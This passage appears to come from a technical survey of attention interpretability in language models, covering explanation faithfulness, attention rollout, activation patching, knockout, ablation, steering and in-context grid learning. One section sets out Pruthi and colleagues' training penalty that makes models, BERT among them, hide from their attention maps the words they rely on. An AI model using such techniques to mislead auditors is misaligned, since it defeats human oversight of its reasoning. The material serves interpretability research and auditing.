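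Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

1. Give every word the same weight and retrain the model. If it performs equally well, the task doesn't need attention and can't show whether attention explains anything.
2. Train the same model eight times from different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
3. Use the weights in a simple model that processes each word separately, and see whether they help it.
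4. Train a complete model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights.

The first test ruled out both news datasets because equal weights lowered performance by less than 0.01. In the second test, the weights hardly varied between training runs for film-review sentences but varied a lot for hospital notes of patients without diabetes. Finding very different weights for those notes is therefore less surprising.

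The table gives results for the remaining datasets as F1 scores, which combine a classifier's precision and recall and are at most 1.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
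| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversarial model's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself, so the LSTM's weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task. On both film-review datasets, the simple model did worse with the adversarial model's weights than with equal weights. But a word can be useful to a second model without being one the LSTM relied on, so this test doesn't show whether the weights explain the LSTM's predictions.

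The fourth test partly supports Jain and Wallace. Like them, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured the difference between two sets of weights with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. On full film reviews, an adversarial model with a divergence of 0.405 matched the original model's performance, and another with a divergence of 0.691 still scored 0.888. But on the diabetes notes, the score fell to 0.645 when the weights no longer overlapped. How much a trained model's attention weights can change without much loss of performance therefore depends on the task.

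### Training a model to hide what it uses

A dishonest developer could exploit this freedom. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention weight. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total weight on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.069 if the words receive half the weight and 0.001 if they receive 1 per cent.

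One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a dataset where gender helps predict the answer. The chosen words were the ones that reveal gender. The researchers tested LSTMs and also BERT, a transformer in which tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. In each cell with two figures, the first is for ordinary training and the second for training with the penalty.

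| Model and task | Weight on the chosen words | Accuracy | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, occupation | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, occupation | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| BERT, gender from pronouns | 80.8% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| BERT, film review plus an unrelated sentence | 59.0% → under 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.9% | 50.4% |
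| LSTM, film review plus an unrelated sentence | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |

The occupation task provides the weakest evidence, because the models did nearly as well without the gender words. The two other BERT results are much stronger, since BERT could not have kept its accuracy without using the chosen words. The LSTM in the last row lost most of its advantage over guessing, so the method doesn't always work.

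Pruthi and colleagues found that the simpler models kept the information in two ways. The LSTM passed it to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the remaining weight on the pronouns to zero, the LSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99 per cent of biographies. A model that couldn't pass information between words made the vectors of the chosen words longer, so a small weight was enough. This is the reverse of an attention sink, which combines a large weight with a short value vector.

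### Plausible and faithful explanations

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to a model's attention. When the highlights came from the ordinary LSTM, the students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. When they came from the model with manipulated attention, the students judged that gender had influenced none, although that model used gender too. They rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons at 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary model and 2.67 for the manipulated one. An adversarial model in the style of Wiegreffe and Pinter, which often put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word, was rated 1.00. Three people are a very small sample, but their answers were almost unanimous.

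An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it identifies what produced the output. The manipulated highlighting was fairly plausible but not faithful. Conversely, if a model classifies a review as negative because of its punctuation, a faithful explanation will point to the punctuation and look absurd. People's ratings can therefore measure only how plausible an explanation is.

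Much of the dispute depends on whether a researcher wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the existence of alternative weights doesn't undermine an explanation that only has to be plausible, and that testing plausibility requires human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not use. But they agree that the adversarial results should concern anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. A researcher who wants to know what a context changed inside a model needs a faithful explanation.

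### Different weights, same output

Transformers have further problems that appear only partly in single-layer classifiers. One is that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. Suppose three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) both give 2. The second set equals the first plus 0.2 × (1, −2, 1), which changes neither the sum of the weights nor the weighted average of the values.

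Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general condition. If a head reads from n positions and its value vectors have d entries, the number of independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output is at least

n − d − 1

In Llama-3.1-8B, d is 128, so at the last token of a 1,400-token text, each head's weights can change in at least 1,271 such directions, though only slightly where a weight is already close to zero.

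Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the toy example, both sets of weights have the effective attention (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative. The third position gets the largest number, even though the weights (0, 1, 0) give it no weight. Effective attention shows what the output depends on mathematically, but no longer shows how much weight the head gave each position. In BERT, using effective attention removed a peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and their sum at 1.

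*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts only alternative weights that the head could compute. This excludes many alternatives, since a query with 128 entries can't set 1,400 weights independently. The objection resembles the one against adversarial weights for LSTMs.

The recorded weights are the ones the head used, so the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the record wrong. Comparing two contexts is harder, because a visible change in the weights may have no effect. A researcher can check by multiplying the change in each weight by the value vector at that position, with the values held fixed, and adding up the results. If the sum is close to zero, the shift in attention hardly changed the head's output.

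### When a position no longer stands for its word

After the first layer, an attention head operates on hidden states that already contain information from other words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden state in BERT. A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30 per cent of positions. Yet a trained linear transformation could match 93 per cent of the last layer's hidden states to the right token in the sentence.

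Attention rollout tries to trace attention back to the original words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights of all heads in a layer into one table W. They combine it with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream, and multiply the results across layers:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I,  rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose a two-layer model processes the words "marinated lamb tasted". In the first layer, "lamb" attends only to "marinated", and the other two words attend only to themselves. In the second layer, "tasted" attends only to "lamb". The second layer's attention pattern suggests that "tasted" draws information only from "lamb", but rollout assigns 25 per cent to "marinated", 25 per cent to "lamb" and 50 per cent to "tasted" itself.

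Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, this effect had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. In the first layer, the correlation with the raw weights was 0.69, which fits the idea that mixing between words causes the problem. But on a version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the lack of any test that uses a measure of relevance from outside the model.

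Rollout ignores value vectors and MLP layers, and it assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally. It therefore counts an attention sink in full even if the sink has hardly any effect. In decoder-only models, rollout also favours early tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema warn. If three tokens spread their attention evenly over everything they can see, two layers of rollout at the third token give 32 per cent to the first token and 24 per cent to the second. This difference arises entirely because tokens can't attend to later ones. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) studies rollout's mathematical properties.

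### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supported or opposed the output. For example, a restaurant review may call the service "good" and the food "horrible garbage". If a model classifies the review as negative, "good" may still have a large weight, even though it makes that classification less likely.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the word with the largest weight and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its answer rose, since this meant the word had opposed the answer. They also tested products of the attention weight and its gradient. For the single-layer classifier above, the gradient of the summed score with respect to αₜ is sₜ, so the product αₜsₜ is the signed contribution of word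 t.

| Measure | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation needs to identify the direction of a word's effect, but the last row of their table suggests that direction is only part of the problem. The size of the gradient doesn't show direction, yet including it reduced violations at least as much as including the sign did. Raw attention must therefore also fail because the word with the highest weight is often not the most influential one.

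Multiplying the attention weight by the length of the vector still doesn't indicate direction, because lengths, like weights, are never negative. This measure and raw attention did worst in the tests. The text models were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and the transformers answered questions about images, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

### What carries over to decoder-only models

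In any softmax attention head, different weights can produce the same output, and longer contexts allow more such alternatives. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a prediction. The correlations of 0.08 to 0.47 between attention weights and word importance, however, come from single-layer classifiers. A model with 1,024 heads has no single set of weights to compare with word importance.

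Mixing is also more limited in decoder-only models. In a bidirectional LSTM, the hidden state at an early "was" can contain information from a later "waste". In a decoder-only model, whatever a head copies from "was" comes from that word or the text before it.

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 described earlier had mixed results. When Qwen3.5-9B lost most of one layer's attention to the correct dictionary entry, its answers stayed correct. The LSTMs' predictions also changed little under large changes in attention, but Qwen's answers stayed correct because later attention layers compensated. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, changing how much weight the contextual heads gave to the relevant document strongly affected accuracy, so the finding that weights hardly matter does not apply to all heads and tasks.

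Weights alone also identify the important heads better in some models than in others, as the comparison with Logit-Contribution Scoring showed. A researcher therefore can't assume that a result about attention in one model holds for another.

The training penalty from Pruthi and colleagues can be applied to any model whose attention weights are adjustable by training, including models that aren't classifiers. Their BERT results show that attention can be manipulated this way even in a model with many layers and heads. An auditor who did not control a model's training should not treat its attention maps as evidence of what it ignores.

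### Which claims an attention map supports

Suppose a chatbot recommends a hotel, and one attention head gives a weight of 0.4 to the word "quiet" in the user's first message. The attention map alone supports only the first claim in this table.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This head could read from the position of "quiet" | None |
| Its attention moved there when the context changed | The same measurement in a control context of equal length |
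| It copied much from that position | The value vector after the output projection |
| What it copied came from the word "quiet" | A run with another word there, to see whether the value vector changes |
| What it copied directly favoured this hotel | The signed contribution to the hotel's logit |
| The model used what the head copied | An intervention, such as patching the head's output or blocking its attention to that position |
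| The word "quiet" caused the recommendation | Repeated runs with the word changed, and controls for the wording |

A researcher can test the last claim without an attention map by changing the user's message and comparing the answers. To claim that the word caused the recommendation through this head, the researcher must also show that the effect of changing the word shrinks when the head can't pass the information on.

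A low weight on "quiet" would not show that the model did not use the word. Another head may have attended to it, or an earlier layer may have copied its information to a later position that this head attended to. The model may have used the word even if deleting it leaves the recommendation unchanged, because the user may have asked for a peaceful street two messages later, which would provide the same information.

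## Testing whether a measured shift affects the output

Attention weights and probes don't show whether the model used the information they point to. To find out, a researcher has to change an internal value and see whether the answer changes.

### Information in the hidden state that the answer doesn't reflect

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied errors on a simple memory task. Their prompts set KEY1 = [apple] and later KEY2 = [banana], with filler text after each, and then asked for KEY1. The answer is always one of about 50 words, so guessing succeeds about 2 per cent of the time. To make the task harder, they scattered 12 copies of the wrong value through the filler.

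With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right value in 20 per cent of 800 trials. In 64 per cent of its failures, it named another of the 50 words. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the trials to predict the right value from the hidden state at the last token, and tested it on the trials in the other half where the model had named a wrong word. The probe predicted the right value in 1.9 per cent of these trials at the embedding, 8.3 per cent at a middle layer and 73.9 per cent at the final layer. With 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly, but the probe still predicted the right value in 39.0 per cent of the trials where the model named a wrong word.

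Karim and colleagues describe the gap with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With V for the right value, H for the hidden state and Y for the model's choice among the 50 words, the available information is I(V; H), the used information is I(V; Y), and

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

The ratio can't exceed 1 because the model computes its choice from the hidden state. The accuracies give an estimate of at least 0.45 nats of information about the right value in the model's choices and about 2.32 in the probe's, out of a possible 3.91. Because 0.45 is a minimum, these estimates don't show that the model's choices carry less information than the probe's. For example, a model that always named the word after the right one on a fixed list would be wrong every time, but the right value could still be worked out from its answers.

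Here, information counts as "used" only if it determines the answer. It may have raised the right value's logit above those of 48 other words, but not above that of the word the filler repeated. It would then have affected the output too weakly to determine the answer. We can distinguish a weak effect from no effect by changing the hidden state, but not by only reading it.

### Activation patching

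Suppose a chatbot recommends the Park Hotel when a user asks for "somewhere quiet" and the Station Hotel when the user asks for "somewhere lively". A researcher wants to know whether one attention head causes the difference.

1. Run the "quiet" prompt (the clean prompt) and save the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the "lively" prompt (the corrupted prompt) and record the logits.
3. Run the "lively" prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one.

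With m for the logit of "Park" minus the logit of "Station", the result is

recovery = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If m is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The head's output alone restores half of the difference in m between the two prompts.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this logit difference over probabilities, which respond very unevenly to changes in logits. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but one of 27 per cent to 73 per cent. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a patch can increase the logit difference merely by damaging the model, if the damage lowers the logit of the wrong answer. If "Station" falls from 5 to 3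 while "Park" stays at 3, the recovery is still 0.33. Checking each logit separately reveals this.

Patching can't find components that treat both prompts alike, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that handle the language.

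Patching clean values into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. If two heads each carry the user's wish and either one is enough, corrupting one doesn't change the answer, so the necessity test misses both. The sufficiency test misses both when the model needs the two heads together, because restoring only one doesn't change the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged answer as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. The information may also have been in the patched value but had no effect without a second value.

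Sufficiency is also less informative in later layers, because a saved value from layer 30 already reflects what the 29 earlier layers computed from the clean prompt. Replacing the last token's final hidden state always gives a recovery of 1, so that result doesn't show where the preference for the Park Hotel arose.

Karim and colleagues patched about 160 pairs of prompts per model. The clean prompt in each pair had random filler, and the corrupted one had the filler with the repeated wrong value. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the attention output of layer 33 gave the highest recovery, 0.18, and the MLP output of the last layer gave the lowest, −0.20. They conclude that late attention layers restore the right value and late MLP layers corrupt it. But the negative recovery means that the last layer's MLP output supported the right value less in the successful run than in the failed run, perhaps because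 this MLP reduces the model's preference for whichever answer is ahead.

### Blocking attention between positions

A researcher can also block attention from one position to another. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of visual distraction, describes the usual procedure, attention knockout, which sets the score for that pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weight is then exactly 0, so the head copies nothing from the second position to the first.

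The remaining weights rise to make up for it, as the toy head from the first section shows at "lamb".

| | the | marinated | lamb | Mixture of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.18 | (0.91, 0.27) |
| Score for "marinated" set to minus infinity | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | (0.67, 1.00) |
| Weight on "marinated" set to 0 after the softmax | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | (0.18, 0.27) |

Blocking "marinated" before the softmax nearly quadruples the other two weights, so if the answer changes, the cause may be the missing adjective or the extra weight on the other words. Removing its weight after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged but shrinks the head's output vector. If both methods give the same result, a researcher can be more confident that the missing information matters. Blocking before the softmax is less of a problem in a head with a strong sink. If a sentence has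 5 per cent of the weight in such a head, blocking it raises each of the other weights by only about a twentieth, and most of the freed weight goes to the sink.

A further control is to block other connections in the same layers. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how a model chooses among labelled options, blocks one kind of connection at a time in every head, usually in four consecutive layers. Examples are the connections from an option's marker to its name, to its description or to the other options. If blocking any of these harmed the choice equally, the harm would be little evidence that the names in particular matter.

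*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used knockout to find the layers in which a model's prediction depends on the subject of a factual statement. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60 per cent. Attention was blocked in 9 layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the experiment in several languages and found that blocking attention in layers 10 to 20 hurt performance on both English and non-English prompts.

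Such a result supports the claim that information passes directly between those positions in those layers. If the output doesn't change, the information may have taken another route, for example through a word in between.

### Removing a component

Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is usually the better choice, because many components add something constant that later layers depend on. Suppose one entry of a head's output averages 5 and is 5.5 in the prompt under study. Setting it to the average removes only the 0.5 that is specific to this prompt, whereas setting it to zero also removes the usual 5.

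If removing components makes the model's answers worse, the answers depended on those components. The result doesn't show what information the components carried, or whether they are specific to the task. A researcher therefore also needs to remove the same number of random components for comparison, and to test the model on other tasks.

A small effect is harder to interpret because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components replaced about 70 per cent of a removed component's contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. In a more extreme case, Qwen3.5-9B kept answering dictionary questions after one layer lost most of its attention to the correct entry.

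One control is to remove the suspected substitutes together with the original component. Another is to hold all later components at their outputs from the ordinary run, so that they can't react, and measure only the direct effect. Path patching is more selective because it changes what one component sends to another and leaves what it sends to every other component unchanged.

Ablation can also reveal a component that works against the correct answer. In Gemma-2-2b-it, Karim and colleagues found two heads whose clean outputs improved the failed runs when patched in, with recoveries of 0.17 and 0.12. Removing the first head from the failed runs raised the right value's margin over its competitor by 0.51, while removing the second lowered it by 0.32. Patching alone did not show that the first head had favored the wrong answer in those runs and the second had favored the right one.

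### Steering and vectors of equal length

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden state:

h ← h + αv

A common choice for v is the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of prompts, such as requests for quiet hotels and requests for lively ones. α sets the strength. If the recommendations change, this direction can influence the output, but the model may not use it in ordinary runs.

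Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model, so a measured shift has to have a larger effect than random vectors of equal length. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of each result. Adding the difference vector for the two operations raised the share of answers that fit the other operation from 4 to 94 per cent. The strongest control vector of equal length reached 33 per cent, so without the control a researcher might have credited the whole effect to the direction.

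The effect of steering also depends on the context, as the reversed effect after Gemma's chakras conversation showed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke calculated a vector from examples of a comparison task and added it to prompts in which the task was unclear. The success rate rose from 27 to 80 per cent. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer.

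### Values the model never computes

All four interventions can produce internal values that don't occur in ordinary runs, so the model's reaction may reveal little about its normal computation. One way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this to swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the importance of MLP layers around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

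Noise reversed the apparent role of one head in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". A head in the first layer helps the model notice that "John" occurs twice. When noise was added to the second "John", the head seemed to harm performance, probably because the noise had disrupted its attention to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda describe this evidence as tentative, but they recommend replacing words instead, which keeps the prompt ordinary. The auditing steps in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) include checking that the corrupted prompt is the kind the model normally handles and that it changes the model's behaviour.

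Patching in values from a real run can also mislead. Quirke cites work by Makelov and colleagues on patches that replace only the part of a hidden state along one direction. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) in the clean run and (−1, 0) in the corrupted run, and later layers read only the second entry. Patching the whole state has no effect. But if the researcher patches only the projection onto u = (0.71, 0.71) from the clean run into the corrupted run, the projection changes from −0.71 to 0.71, and the patched state is (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, which occurred in neither run, so the patch changes the output through a pathway the model wasn't using. Repeating the patch with the whole hidden state exposes the problem, because the output then stays the same.

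### How long earlier tokens matter

Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested up to which layer a model needs the hidden states of earlier tokens. They changed these states from a chosen layer on, but left the current token's own state alone, in three ways:

- They replaced the earlier states with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled their entries.
- They froze the earlier states, so that all higher layers read the same version.
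- They skipped the attention layers and kept only the MLP layers.

The table shows roughly how many of the 32 layers had to run normally before the change did no harm.

| Task and model | Frozen | Random or shuffled | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries, three models | 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| Sums with single digits, Llemma-7B | 16 | About 29 | Always harmful |
| Questions about a passage, Llama2-7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
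| Questions about a passage, Yi-6B | 25 | Always harmful | Always harmful |
| Questions about a passage, Mistral-7B | 30 | Always harmful | Always harmful |

For the prompts about capitals, they also replaced the hidden state at "Italy" with the one at "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made in the lower two thirds of the layers, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third, because the information needed for the answer had already moved to later tokens.

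The cases without harm are the most informative. If a model still answers correctly when its upper layers can read only random vectors, those layers don't need the earlier text. Harm is more ambiguous, because the random vectors also replace the attention sink and may add noise to every head. On the sums, freezing did no harm from layer 16 on, but random vectors did harm until almost the last layer. The upper layers must therefore still read the digits, although the versions from layer 16 are good enough.

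Ben Artzy and Schwartz propose that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it internally. This account fits the results for questions about capitals well, the results for sums less well, and Mistral's answers to questions about passages hardly at all. An attention shift measured in layer 28 may be essential for computing a sum but irrelevant to answering a question about a capital.

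### Which connections carry a task

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gemma-2 2B infers a task from examples, such as a list of countries with their capitals. The researchers cut a connection between two positions by replacing the keys and values that one reads from the other with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout. The position being read still has a key, so it still receives some attention weight, unlike in a knockout.

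They first cut every connection between positions, in all layers and heads, except those that the simplest account requires. In that account, each answer in the list attends to its own question, and the last token attends to all the answers and the new question. They then restored some of the connections between examples. The table gives accuracy with ten examples.

| Task | Whole model | Examples kept separate | Some connections between examples |
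|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | Not needed |
| Past tense of a verb | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Capital of a country | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

For capitals and capitalisation, the model evidently needs information to pass from earlier examples to later ones. Bakalova and colleagues chose which connections to restore partly by these same accuracies, which could inflate the figures in the last column. But the same selections also preserved at least 90 per cent of the accuracy of the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

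In a harder test, seven of the ten past-tense examples used verbs like "put", whose two forms are identical, so the task could also have been copying. The whole model still scored 95 per cent, but only 56 per cent with the examples kept separate. A larger set of connections brought this back to 90 per cent. Within that set, the researchers changed what the last token read from the examples:

| Examples replaced | Source of the new keys and values | Accuracy |
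|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| The seven ambiguous ones | Prompt with only ambiguous examples | 0.90 |
| The seven ambiguous ones | Prompt with only clear examples | 0.94 |
| The three clear ones | Prompt with only ambiguous examples | 0.02 |
| The three clear ones | Prompt with only clear examples | 0.46 |

In the last row, accuracy surprisingly fell by half even though the replacements came from clear examples. Those examples had no ambiguous neighbours. The ambiguous examples must therefore have changed the hidden states of the clear ones in a way that helped the model choose the right task.

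In another test, Bakalova and colleagues took the connections from the answers to the last token and replaced only the keys, or only the queries, with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five tasks. They conclude that these connections convey the task through the value vectors rather than the attention weights. However, the replacement prompts had the same layout, so the keys could still mark which positions held answers. The test shows that it doesn't matter which examples most resemble the new question, but it leaves open whether the last token could attend to any position without reducing accuracy.

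### Moving a computation into another prompt

If an attention head stores the choice between addition and subtraction, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He first looked for heads that met three weaker conditions: removing the head harmed one kind of prompt more than the others, a probe could identify the task from its output, and restoring its original output within the same prompt reversed the harm.

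Qwen's answers to questions about clock times were a promising case. Removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less likely. For other kinds of prompt, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486. The most important of the five heads was in the first layer, and restoring its output at the prompt's tokens undid 82 per cent of the effect of removing it.

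Quirke then moved that head's output from a prompt that adds hours into a matched prompt that subtracts them. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose more, by 1.338, in the control, where both prompts required the same operation. The head's output evidently carried general information about the source prompt, which is plausible for a first-layer head because its only input is embeddings.

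In the main comparison, eight heads and groups of heads passed the repair test at the prompt's tokens, but none of them transferred a computation cleanly. Some had almost no effect, such as one head in Llama and one in Mistral that each produced a change of 0.001. Others changed the scores no more than the controls did.

Steering gave a similar result for arithmetic problems such as (a + b) × c in Qwen. A probe could easily distinguish addition from subtraction in the inner operation, but adding the corresponding direction never changed the answer from addition's to subtraction's or the reverse, in 32 trials of each. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9 per cent.

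The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also had no known case where moving a head's output overrides an explicit instruction in a large model, so the method might miss such a state if one exists. The computation may also depend on MLP layers, or on a group of heads that he did not move together.

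## A disputed case: word grids learned from context

Researchers have used averaged hidden states, attention scores and interventions to study the same small task. They agree that the model's hidden states contain a structure matching the one behind the text, but they disagree about whether the model uses it.

### A map in the hidden states

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated text like "apple bird milk sand sun" with a random walk, which starts at one word and moves at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B reads the text, which never mentions a grid, and predicts the next word. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to the current word's neighbours. Guessing at random among the 16 words would score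 about 19 per cent, and the model reaches about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 words.

Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states at layer 26 of 32 over the latest 50 tokens, then ran a principal component analysis on the 16 averages. With enough context, the words' positions along the first two components resembled the grid, though somewhat squeezed at the edges.

To measure this without a plot, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

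E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|²

Here hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. Take three words in a line, apple – bird – milk, with these averages early and late in a text:

| | apple | bird | milk | Squared distance apple–bird | bird–milk | apple–milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
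| Late | (1, 1, 0) | (½, 1, ½) | (0, 1, 1) | ½ | ½ | 2 |

If we count each pair once, the energy falls from 4 to 1. It would also fall if all the vectors became more alike, so researchers often divide it by the sum over all pairs, neighbours or not. This normalised energy falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

Park and colleagues proved that if a set of vectors has the lowest energy possible for a given spread, plotting the vectors along their first principal components reproduces the graph. The plot and the low energy therefore count as one finding.

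In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model can perform the task because it reorganises its hidden states. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because an earlier process could produce both the grid and, a little later, the correct predictions.

They also considered whether the model just repeats what it has seen. They modelled a memoriser that always answers correctly once a word has appeared in the text. With n words and a text of length l, its expected accuracy is

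1 − ((n − 1) / n)ˡ

For a grid of 16 words, this exceeds 99 per cent after 100 words of context. Llama improves much more slowly, first gradually and then steeply, so Park and colleagues reject memorisation. But the comparison rules out only a perfect memoriser. A model that copies imperfectly and needs to see a pair of words many times would also improve slowly.

### Copying pairs of words

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying is enough to do the task. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, an induction circuit raises the probability of "bird" after the next "apple". Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so every word copied this way is a valid answer.

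To test this, Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by their induction and previous-token scores on repeated random tokens. He then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero while the model read walks of 1,400 words.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
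| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

The most informative result comes from removing the 32 induction heads, which leaves the grid intact but cuts accuracy by more than half, so an intact grid is not enough for good predictions. Removing previous-token heads damages both the grid and accuracy, as expected under either account, because these heads also supply the information that induction heads search for. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model could predict accurately without the grid.

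Without the top induction heads, accuracy also keeps rising as the text gets longer. Weaker induction heads or some other mechanism may be responsible. Without the previous-token heads, accuracy levels off.

Hosseini and colleagues ran a control for copying on their six-by-six grid, but it doesn't settle the question either. They found that showing the model the five-word test walk once beforehand made little difference to its predictions. However, a walk of 1,024 words already takes each step between neighbours about eight or nine times in each direction, so seeing those steps once more would hardly help a model that copies pairs.

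### How averaging produces a grid

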